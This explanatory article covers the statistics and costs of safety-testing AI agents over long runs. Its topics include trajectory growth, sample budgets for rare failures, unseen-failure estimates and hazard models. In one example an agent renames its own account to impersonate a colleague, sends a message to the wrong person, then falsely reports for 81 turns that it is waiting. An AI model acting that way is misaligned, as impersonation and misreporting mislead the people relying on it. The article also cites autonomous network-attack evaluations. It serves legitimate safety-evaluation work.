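# The growth of possible trajectories and the cost of testing AI systems over long runs

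## What is a trajectory, and how fast does the number of possible ones grow?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a task, picks an action such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result, and picks again until it finishes or hits a limit. A long conversation with a chatbot follows the same loop, with a person's replies in place of the results. Developers test both kinds of system before release by running them and watching for failures such as a deleted database, a leaked password, or a recipe for a poison. Testing is hard partly because an agent can take a great many routes through a single task, and a failure may occur on only a few of them.

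The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length. This is easy to prove, and people usually cite it to explain why long runs are hard to test, but it is a poor guide to how much work the testing takes.

### The parts of a run

ALFWorld is a simulated household that an agent explores by reading and typing text. In one task, "put some saltshaker on cabinet", the agent reads a description of the room, types a command such as "go to countertop 1", reads what is on the countertop, and continues until it has found a saltshaker and put it on a cabinet. *GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) charts ten successful runs of this task by Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model. The agent began by looking around in five of the runs and went straight to countertop 1 in the other five.

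The household is the *environment*, meaning everything outside the agent that responds to its actions. The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where the agent is, what it holds, and what it has learned so far. An agent that returns to countertop 1 after searching three drawers is therefore in a different state from one that has just arrived. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened. A *step* is one action and the environment's response to it. In a conversation, a step is one turn.

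A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states, actions and observations in one run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists these in order: the starting state, the first action, the resulting observation, the new state, the next action, and so on until the run ends. The number of steps, $T$, is the *horizon*. A *prefix* is the part of a trajectory up to a given step. For example, many saltshaker runs might share the prefix "look around, then go to countertop 1".

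Each trajectory also has a probability. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) gives the standard formula for the agent's part of it, which is the product of the probabilities of all its actions, each conditional on the task and the entire history before it. If the environment is random too, the product also includes the probability of each observation.

### The count

Suppose that $b$ distinct continuations are available at every step, where $b$ is called the *branching factor*. A continuation consists of the agent's action and the environment's response, so five possible commands with two possible results each give ten continuations. After one step there are $b$ possible prefixes. Each can continue in $b$ ways, so there are $b^2$ after two steps and $b^T$ after $T$ steps.

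With 10 possible continuations at each step, a 20-step run has $10^{20}$ possible trajectories. One more step multiplies that total by ten, and doubling the number of steps squares it. A laboratory that completed a million runs a second would need about three million years to try all $10^{20}$. Twenty steps is not a long run, since the three models that Ma and colleagues tested averaged between 22 and 33 steps on ALFWorld tasks.

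Relaxing the assumptions changes little. If the number of continuations varies from step to step, the total is the product of the numbers at each step. If a run may stop early, the shorter trajectories add only about 11% to the $10^{20}$, because most paths in a branching tree end at its last level.

The numbers are even larger at the level of tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that this allows about $10^{47}$ sequences of 10 tokens, a length shorter than most sentences.

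### Most of the tree is nearly empty

The vast majority of those $10^{47}$ sequences are gibberish that the model will never produce, so counting them equally with English sentences overstates the variety a tester will see.

Entropy, the standard measure of how uncertain a random choice is, gives a better count. For options with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$ it is $H = -\sum p_i \ln p_i$, and $e^H$ is the number of equally likely options that would be just as uncertain. Imagine an agent with ten possible actions that takes its favourite 91% of the time and each of the other nine 1% of the time. Then

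$$H = -(0.91 \ln 0.91 + 9 \times 0.01 \ln 0.01) \approx 0.50, \qquad e^{H} \approx 1.65.$$

The agent has ten options but behaves as if it had 1.65. If every step looks like this, a 20-step run has roughly $1.65^{20}$, or 22,000, effective trajectories instead of $10^{20}$. About 15% of runs will follow the single most likely trajectory, in which the agent takes its most likely action at every step.

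Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, apply this idea to text. They divide the entropy of the model's whole output by the output's length $N$, then exponentiate to get the *effective branching factor*. This is the number of branches at each step of an evenly branching tree with $N$ levels and the same effective number of endings. On science and mathematics questions from a standard exam benchmark, six models built on Meta's Llama had values between 1.23 and 1.35 per token. Much of the narrowing comes from training models to follow instructions, which in some cases cut the factor at the start of an answer from 12 to 1.2. The factor also tends to fall as the answer goes on, but an unexpected message from the environment raises it again. This matters for agents because their environments keep sending them messages.

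Real outputs vary in length, so the point at which a model stops is another source of uncertainty. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) adds the entropy of the length to the entropy of the content. The exponential of this sum is the effective number of complete sequences.

Accounting for entropy reduces the base of the exponential but not the exponent, so the number of effective trajectories still grows exponentially with length. The agent with 1.65 effective actions per step has 22,000 effective trajectories at 20 steps and about $3 \times 10^{43}$ at 200. With 1.23 effective choices per token, a ten-token answer has about eight effective versions and a thousand-token answer has about $10^{90}$.

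The other limitation, which is more serious for anyone looking for rare failures, is that entropy weights each sequence by its probability. A disastrous sequence that occurs once in a million runs adds about 0.000014 to the total and has no visible effect on the effective count. The measurements on Llama models leave out even more of the rare sequences, because the sampling settings discarded the least likely tokens at each position, which together held up to about a tenth of the probability. A model with a low effective branching factor therefore behaves repetitively in typical runs but could still behave unsafely in rare ones.

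A run can be improbable even if each of its steps is plausible. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) compared an agent before and after training by trial and error. The untrained model gave the trained model's individual actions about the same probability as its own, but the small differences compounded over whole successful runs. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities reached about 228, which is a factor of $10^{99}$ if the logarithms are natural, so the untrained model would essentially never have produced the same sequence of actions.

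### Different words, same actions

Much of the remaining variety is paraphrase. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-style tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Depending on the model, ten runs of a task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 distinct sequences of tools. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tools and their order were identical. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, found a similar range, 2.3 to 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs, on questions that take about five steps to answer. Questions that took more steps produced more variety. Ten runs can show at most ten sequences and will usually miss anything that happens once in a thousand runs, so these figures measure only ordinary variety.

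Different routes can also rejoin. In the saltshaker example, all ten runs converged on countertop 2 and then took identical actions to the end. Ma and colleagues merged equivalent situations, which reduced the ten runs' 60 actions to 11 states and 14 distinct moves between them. This kind of merging is older than language models. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) handles the exponential number of driving trajectories by assuming that what happens next depends only on the current state, so the tester can analyze states without tracking how the car reached them.

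Merging is legitimate only if the discarded detail doesn't matter, which is hard to know in advance. "Go to" commands make up 41 to 60% of the steps in ALFWorld, so a count that ignored the destination would lump together quite different decisions. Even a difference in phrasing alone can matter. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on real software bugs and found that repeated runs of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of their tokens, even at temperature 0, where a model is supposed to always pick its most likely token. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" in one run and "Let me check the Django source code" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while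 the second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

If a tester counts every token as a branch, most of the branches will be different wordings of the same thing. Counting only tool names will occasionally group a successful run with a failed one. Counting actions together with their arguments is a reasonable but imperfect compromise.

### What "long" measures

The exponent $T$ needs a unit, and the literature uses several. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a log from a simulated software company. The agent was supposed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run is long when measured in actions (98) and moderately long when measured in time (22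 minutes), but what matters about it is the only two changes it made to the outside world, the new account name and the misdirected message.

Other tests are long in other ways. Runs of Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, sets a time limit of up to eight hours. Benchmarks may also count steps differently. *UltraHorizon* (2025) counts interactions with the environment but leaves out note-taking, status checks and use of a Python interpreter, all of which another benchmark might include. Length also depends on the agent as much as on the task. On the same 50 coding problems, Mehta recorded an average of 10.5 steps for GPT-5 and 81.8 for Gemini 3 Pro. Part of a gap like this may come from unnecessary steps, since repeated failures can turn a job of 20 operations into one of 80.

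From here on, horizon means the number of steps, where a step is one action and its response, or one turn of conversation. Tokens, hours and outside effects are referred to by name. Changing the unit doesn't remove the exponential growth. A step of 100 tokens at 1.23 effective choices per token has about $10^9$ effective wordings, so a coarser unit gives a smaller exponent but a larger base, and the total stays the same unless the tester also treats those wordings as one.

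### Four things a tester might want

Whether any of this is a problem depends on the purpose of the test. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, a review of methods for testing cars, aircraft and robots, distinguish several goals that people tend to run together. For the purpose of budgeting they come down to four:

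1. Cover every possible trajectory, so that no failure can have escaped.
2. Find one failure. (Looking for the likeliest failure is a more demanding version of this.)
3. Estimate how often the failure occurs.
4. Show that the failure is rarer than some bound.

Testing every possible trajectory takes at least $b^T$ runs. Corso and colleagues write that complete coverage of a system with unknown internals needs a prohibitive and possibly infinite number of samples. For any agent of interest, complete coverage is infeasible without some way to merge trajectories.

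With random sampling, the other three aims depend on the failure probability, which is the chance that one complete run contains the failure, and not on the number of trajectories. The earlier tree with 10 continuations and 20 steps has $10^{20}$ trajectories wherever the failures lie. If the agent chooses uniformly at random and one of the ten choices at each step causes the failure, the chance of failure is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%, and the first or second run will probably reveal it. If the failure requires one exact sequence of 20 choices, the chance is $10^{-20}$, and testers will almost certainly never see it.

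Finding a failure by repeated sampling takes about $1/\mu$ runs on average, where $\mu$ is the failure probability. The size of the tree affects this number indirectly, when a longer tree or one with more branches makes the failure less likely, as in the case of the exact sequence. Size also matters when a tester searches deliberately, choosing each message to a chatbot or each disturbance to a car. Such a search can take far fewer than $1/\mu$ runs, but the tester has to decide which branches to follow, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with depth.

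As Yang, Mittal and colleagues stress, finding an input that elicits a failure does not show how often that failure occurs under the model's own output distribution. That frequency matters at scale because a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per run is negligible for a single user but should happen about once in every billion runs. Estimating the probability takes either enough runs to see the failure several times or a method that makes the failure common and then corrects the estimate for that change.

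A tester can show that a failure is rarer than some bound without ever seeing the failure. The number of runs needed depends on the bound and on how much confidence the tester wants. To show that fewer than one run in a thousand fails, a tester needs as many clean runs from an agent that takes 5 steps as from one that takes 500, though each 500-step run costs far more and gives the agent many more chances to go wrong.

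## How many complete runs does it take to find, measure or rule out a rare failure?

If every step of a run carries the same chance of failure $p$, whatever happened before it, the total risk is easy to work out. The agent gets through one step safely with probability $1-p$ and through $T$ steps in a row with probability $(1-p)^T$, so the failure probability of the whole run is

$$\mu = 1-(1-p)^T.$$

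A failure that occurs in one step in 100,000 ($p = 10^{-5}$) therefore occurs in about one run in 1,000 when runs last 100 steps. As long as $pT$ is well below 1, $\mu \approx pT$, so a run with ten times as many steps is about ten times as likely to fail. The agent fails in about 1% of runs at 1,000 steps, 9.5% at 10,000 steps and 63% at 100,000 steps.

The same formula applies to runs as well as steps. An agent that fails in one run in 1,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 runs and a 99.3% chance in 5,000.

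Real steps are not independent, so the formula can be far off. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) describes one case in which GPT-5.5 completed 72.7% of chains of 20 web-service tasks, although its success rate on the separate tasks predicted about 35%. Testers can avoid this problem by counting failures in complete runs, which requires no assumption about what happens inside a run.

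### Three budgets

Suppose a tester starts every run afresh under the same conditions and can tell whether it contains the failure. If each run has probability $\mu$ of failing, $n$ runs contain $n\mu$ failures on average, so finding one takes about $1/\mu$ runs, or 1,000 when $\mu$ is one in 1,000. But the chance that none of those 1,000 runs contains the failure is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%.

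Ruling the failure out takes about three times as many runs. If the failure probability is $\mu$, then $n$ runs all come out clean with probability $(1-\mu)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\mu)} \approx \frac{3}{\mu},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-\mu)$ is close to $-\mu$ when $\mu$ is small. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: after $n$ clean runs, the failure probability is below $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A bound of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

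The 95% means that an agent with a failure probability of one in 1,000 or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the agent is safe. An agent needs a failure probability well below one in 1,000 to have a good chance of passing. One that fails on average once in 3,000 runs completes 3,000 runs without a failure only 37% of the time. A tester who plans from the start to tolerate one failure needs about 4,700 runs.

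Measuring the failure probability is much more expensive. Score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The score has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, and the average of $n$ independent scores has variance $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. Dividing the standard error by $\mu$ gives the relative standard error

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{n\mu}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\mu}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\mu r^2}.$$

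With $\mu = 10^{-3}$ and $r = 0.1$, the tester needs 100,000 runs. The expected number of failures is $n\mu$, so the tester must collect about $1/r^2$ failures, or 100 for a 10% error. A 50% error requires only four failures, which takes 4,000 runs, so a crude estimate takes only slightly more runs than a bound.

All three budgets assume independent runs, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent samples of what users will ask for. If a failure can occur on only 1% of tasks, and shows up in 10% of the runs of those tasks, $\mu$ is again one in 1,000. A tester who runs 3,000 different tasks once each will miss the failure 5% of the time, but one who runs 30 tasks 100 times each will miss it 74% of the time, because none of the 30 tasks is likely to be vulnerable. Wan and colleagues allowed for this in their results, which came from running each model five times in each of eleven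 simulated worlds. Treating the 55 runs as independent would have made the confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be.

When money is short, new tasks are usually a better use of it than repeated runs. *RestoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair simulated power grids, limits costs by leaving out repeated runs in favor of covering more models and scenarios. But a single run per scenario can't show whether an agent fails that scenario every time or only occasionally.

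### Why the number of trajectories drops out

None of these budgets depends on the number of possible trajectories, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 confirms this without any approximation. If $\hat\mu$ is the fraction of $n$ independent runs that fail, then for any margin of error $\varepsilon$,

$$P\big(|\hat\mu - \mu| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

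Setting $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $n = \ln 40 / (2 \times 0.01^2)$, so about 18,400 runs are enough to estimate $\mu$ to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. This number is the same whether the agent has $10^{20}$ possible trajectories or $10^{200}$, because scoring reduces each trajectory to a 0 or a 1. The scores behave like tosses of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability $\mu$. For the same reason, a pollster needs about the same sample size for a large country as for a small one.

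A margin of one percentage point is too wide for rare failures, though, because it can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails once in 1,000 runs. Measuring such a rare failure requires a smaller margin. With a margin of 0.0001, a tenth of that failure probability, Hoeffding's inequality gives 184 million runs. This is far more than necessary because the inequality allows for a failure rate of one half, where scores vary the most. The variance formula, which uses the failure rate of 1 in 1,000, gives about 384,000 runs for the same margin. This is more than the earlier 100,000 because 95% confidence requires 1.96 standard errors instead of one.

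### What the runs cost

Published costs for a single agent run in 2026 differ by a factor of more than 40,000. The longest chains that Wan and colleagues tested typically took a successful agent 14 tool calls, and the average run cost from $0.004 with the small open model gpt-oss-20b to $0.17 with GPT-5.5. A *RestoreBench* run with GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.71. In *Video2World* (2026), coding agents turn videos into interactive simulations, and a run cost about $14 with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, about $6 with GPT-6 Astra, and under $2 with the cheapest class of models.

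The most expensive runs come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to break into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the median successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

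The table multiplies some of these costs by the three budgets for a failure that occurs in one run in 1,000. The last row gives only a rough total because it assumes the median cost is typical.

| Task and model | One run | Expect one failure (1,000 runs) | Bound it (3,000 clean runs) | Measure it to 10% (100,000 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of web-service tasks, gpt-oss-20b | $0.004 | $4 | $12 | $400 |
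| Chain of web-service tasks, GPT-5.5 | $0.17 | $170 | $510 | $17,000 |
| Power-grid repair, GPT-5.6 Sol | $0.71 | $710 | $2,130 | $71,000 |
| Simulation from video, Claude Fable 5.1 | $14 | $14,000 | $42,000 | $1.4 million |
| Attack on a secure network, GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | $168,000 | $504,000 | $16.8 million |

For short tasks, a company that trains frontier models can afford even the largest budget. For day-long tasks, a one-in-1,000 bound costs half a million dollars per failure condition, and a one-in-a-million bound would cost half a billion. It would take more than five years to run 3,000 attacks of 15.4 hours one after another, so the tester also needs many copies of the network.

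GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs of AISI's test. This is enough to show that the model usually succeeds, since it implies with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 78%. If AISI had instead been looking for an unwanted behaviour and seen none in 12 runs, it could only have concluded, with the same confidence, that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 22% of runs.

The same budget would cover more runs with a cheaper model. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives AISI's costs for a network attack test of 100 million tokens as about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But a developer has to test the model it intends to release, and clean runs from a cheaper one provide little evidence about it. Stopping early can also save money, and AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is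 high and stops where the estimates are precise enough. The possible savings are limited for a rare failure, because establishing the one-in-1,000 bound takes at least about 3,000 clean runs under any stopping rule.

### Why long runs cost more per step

A language model has no memory between calls, so at each step the agent's software sends it the whole history again. If every step adds $s$ tokens, the model reads $s$ tokens at the first step, $2s$ at the second, and so on, for a total of

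$$s + 2s + \dots + Ts = \frac{sT(T+1)}{2}.$$

With 1,000 new tokens per step, a 100-step run involves reading about 5 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. Doubling the length to 200 steps quadruples the reading to about 20 million tokens.

The tokens a model writes grow only in proportion to the number of steps, but each usually costs more than a token it reads. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents that help with everyday tasks, about 1,000 runs averaging 20 turns used about 100 million input tokens, including the accumulated history, and 50 million output tokens. The paper reports a cost of $50 to $500 per model. This is a rough estimate, since the listed prices and token counts for the most expensive model give about $1,050.

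Caching reduces the cost of rereading because the provider stores the model's internal calculations for the unchanged part of the history and charges less to reuse them. If reused tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the 100-step run costs as much as 595,000 fresh tokens instead of 5 million, a saving of 88%. The 200-step run costs as much as 2.2 million, which is still 3.7 times the cost of the shorter run, so most of the faster-than-linear growth remains. Agents can avoid that growth by summarizing or deleting old messages, but they risk losing something they need, and the provider has to process the changed part of the history again.

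If the chance of failure were the same at every step, a tester should spend the budget on short runs. The tester would learn as much about that chance from 3,000 runs of 100 steps as from 1,500 runs of 200 steps, because both contain 300,000 steps, but the 1,500 longer runs would cost nearly twice as much in input, even with caching. If the chance changes during a run, short runs could miss the steps where failure is most likely.

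### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

The rule of three applies to a failure the tester can recognize. Testers also want to know how likely the next run is to contain a kind of failure they haven't thought of.

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, published a simple way to estimate the chance that the next run will be of a new kind. If $n$ runs are sorted into kinds, and $f_1$ of those kinds have appeared exactly once, the *Good-Turing estimate* of that chance is $f_1/n$. The reasoning is to treat each run in turn as if it were the next one. Its kind is new to the other runs only if it is the sole example of that kind, which is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ runs. Statisticians call the total probability of all kinds not yet seen the *unseen mass* or *missing mass*. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on the estimate's error that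 shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the bound doesn't depend on the number of possible kinds.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to *fuzzing*, which tests a program by feeding it huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. It treated each path through the program's code as a species and counted crashing and non-crashing versions separately. After 12 hours on libjpeg-turbo, an image-processing library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs without a crash, and 447 paths had occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about $447/63{,}600{,}000$, or $7 \times 10^{-6}$. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 such paths remained and the estimate had fallen to $8 \times 10^{-7}$.

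A first crash would count as a new species, so these figures are also upper bounds on the chance that the next input causes a crash, which Böhme calls the *residual risk*. The bounds are loose because most new paths are harmless. If the inputs had been independent random draws, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of $5 \times 10^{-8}$ after the first 12 hours, about 150 times lower than the Good-Turing bound. Unlike the rule of three, Good-Turing also measures how much of the program's behaviour the test has yet to reach. It can miss failures, though, because a failure doesn't count as new if the tester groups it with familiar runs, as can happen when runs are classified by tool names alone. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) proposes a stricter version for machine-learning systems that counts both unseen situations and those seen fewer than some minimum number of times.

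New discoveries take steadily more testing. In Böhme's example, the first day of fuzzing covered about 98% of the paths that he estimated the fuzzer could reach, and six more days raised this to 99.7%. *UltraFuzz* (2020) summarizes a later empirical law from Böhme and a colleague: finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more. This can happen if, for example, one bug appears once in a thousand inputs, another once in ten thousand, another once in a hundred thousand, and so on, because each further bug then takes about ten times as many inputs as the last. *UltraFuzz* challenges the law with a fuzzer whose speed increases more than proportionally with the number of machines. This is evidence against the first half of the law, but better coordination between machines doesn't by itself make the remaining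 bugs less rare.

Changing the search method may help more than adding machines. According to *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), the rate at which testers discover vulnerabilities falls as a power of time, with an exponent between 2 and 4 for a simple fuzzer and around 0.4 for people collectively hunting bug bounties. On those figures, when a search has run ten times as long, the fuzzer's discovery rate has fallen by a factor of at least 100 and the bounty hunters' by a factor of about 2.5. The unseen mass therefore depends on the sampling method, and a program may still contain many vulnerabilities after a fuzzer has stopped finding any.

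Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, applied the idea to AI agents. Their bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the tester can continue until it falls below a chosen threshold. An ordinary Good-Turing bound loses its guarantee if the tester keeps checking and stops at a favourable moment. They tried their bound on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which an AI judge had identified failures and sorted them into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%, whereas a tester can bound one predefined failure at 10% with about 30 runs without that failure. More sessions were needed because many of the 538 kinds were rare, and a good number of them had to turn up before new ones became uncommon.

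A 10% bound is weak, since it allows one session in ten to show a new kind of failure. It also gives a new way of misformatting a file the same weight as a new way of deleting a database, and it depends on how finely the developer divides failures into kinds. Somebody also has to check the runs. Li and colleagues found that using a cheap, imperfect labeller for most of the checking reduced the number of trusted labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. This is worthwhile if runs are cheap and expert time is expensive, but not at $168 a run.

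### Forecasting from near misses

A count of failures doesn't distinguish between two prompts that both produced a safe answer, even if one would produce a harmful answer once in 100 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference in probability to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

Jones and colleagues first estimate each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it contains the harmful behaviour, and then examine how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. A tester who tries 100 queries will meet about one from the top 1%, while users who send 100,000 will meet about one from the top 0.001%. The researchers convert each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests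 that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line at the high end. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the threshold for the top 1% is an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$ and the threshold for the top 0.1% is $10^{-4}$. Between these thresholds, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line in $\psi$ is straight, the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The worst of 100,000 queries is therefore forecast to fail with probability $10^{-1.78}$, or about once in 60 attempts, although no query in the test failed more than about once in 10,000.

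To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000, for four Anthropic models from 2024. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and the method produced them 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

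They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment, with one answer per query. That chance is $1 - \prod_i (1-p_i)$, the compounding formula with a different probability for each query. Forecasts made from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with about 300 for forecasts that used the bell curve. The total risk was sometimes high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful answer.

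A factor of 20 is a large error, but a tester who applies only the rule of three to 1,000 clean runs learns only that the failure probability is below 0.3%. The forecasts, however, depend on stronger assumptions. Test queries must come from the same distribution as real ones, which won't be true if attackers adapt to the model. The ten highest scores must also reflect the extreme end of the distribution. If the worst behaviour comes from an unusual type of query that is absent from the test, the line will have the wrong slope, and the tester won't be able to tell from the data.

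Applying the method to agents would be harder. Most of the experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be calculated from the model's output probabilities in a single pass, without sampling. That calculation doesn't work for an agent that could delete a database in many different ways over 100 steps. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, with at least 100 answers per query, and the forecasts remained accurate. At that rate, 1,000 agent tasks would take 100,000 runs, as many as it takes to measure a one-in-1,000 failure directly, and 100 runs of a task would usually miss a failure with a probability much below 1%. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by dropping unpromising queries early or by using importance sampling, which makes the failure artificially common and then corrects for the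 change.

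## Does the risk of failure stay the same at every step?

Short runs are the cheapest way to estimate an agent's risk per step, but only if that risk stays the same throughout a run. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can describe how the risk changes. The *survival function* $S(t)$ is the probability that a run gets through its first $t$ steps without failing. The *hazard* $h(t)$ is the chance of failing at step $t$, given no failure before it. A run survives $t$ steps only by getting through each of them, so

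$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t} \big(1-h(u)\big).$$

With a constant hazard $p$, this reduces to the earlier formula $(1-p)^t$, which decays geometrically. For small $p$, it is almost the same as the exponential curve $e^{-pt}$.

A constant hazard is *memoryless*. An agent that has survived 500 steps is as likely to survive the next 100 as a fresh agent is to survive its first 100. Only a constant hazard has this property. If past survival makes no difference, then $S(s+t) = S(s)\,S(t)$ for all $s$ and $t$, so $S(2) = S(1)^2$, $S(3) = S(1)^3$ and so on, which is geometric decay with $p = 1 - S(1)$.

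The *Weibull* curve is the usual next step up in complexity:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}.$$

The scale $\lambda$ is the time by which 63% of runs have failed. The shape $\kappa$ determines how the hazard changes over time, because the hazard is proportional to $t^{\kappa-1}$. When $\kappa = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is exponential. The hazard falls over time when $\kappa$ is below 1. With $\kappa = 0.6$, for example, it drops by about a quarter every time $t$ doubles. When $\kappa$ is above 1, the hazard rises, so with $\kappa = 2$ it is twice as high at step 200 as at step 100.

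### Do AI agents have a half-life?

The best-known attempt to find how an AI agent's risk of failure changes during a task uses data from METR, a research non-profit. METR gives agents a set of mostly software tasks and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then calculates each model's *50% time horizon*, the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds on half its attempts. The time horizon doesn't measure the number of steps in a run.

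Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. The 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a one-hour half-life would complete 25% of two-hour tasks.

The model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for the agent to complete it reliably. The length at which success has probability $q$ is $\ln q / \ln 0.5$ times the half-life, or about a third of the half-life for 80% success and about 1/70 of it for 99%. The agent with a one-hour half-life would therefore reach 99% only on tasks that take a person 52 seconds or less. The best AI model in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon was therefore about a quarter of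 its 50% horizon instead of the predicted third, a difference Ord considered within the margin of error.

Ord judged that the exponential curve, which has one adjustable parameter, fitted about as well as METR's own logistic curve, which has two. But he did no formal comparison, called the evidence suggestive, and left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task. The human results didn't fit the exponential curve. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded at more than 20% of tasks that long.

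Hamilton (2026) then refitted the data with Weibull curves. Every model had a $\kappa$ below 1, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9, and the value for people was about 0.37. Taken at face value, this means that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, and that this effect is stronger in people. But the Weibull curve fitted no better than METR's logistic curve, as each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves nearly coincide where success is between 20% and 80%, but at very high success rates the Weibull gives time horizons 10 to 100 times shorter than the logistic does.

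Within two weeks, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that the hazard probably declines, mainly because $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model. If $\kappa = 0.6$, an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 3 seconds, whereas the half-life model predicts 52 seconds. On ten-hour tasks it succeeds 6% of the time, compared with the predicted 0.1%. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", since the logistic curve makes them about 20 times longer than the Weibull does.

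More careful curve fitting has not settled whether the risk of failure stays the same at every step. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compared many curves by how well they predicted results on each family of tasks when that family was left out of the fit. The Weibull did about as well as most of the logistic versions, and the best was a logistic with the same slope for every model. The fits can also respond oddly to small changes in the data. When METR edited the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing a few failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper.

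### How easy and hard tasks imitate a falling hazard

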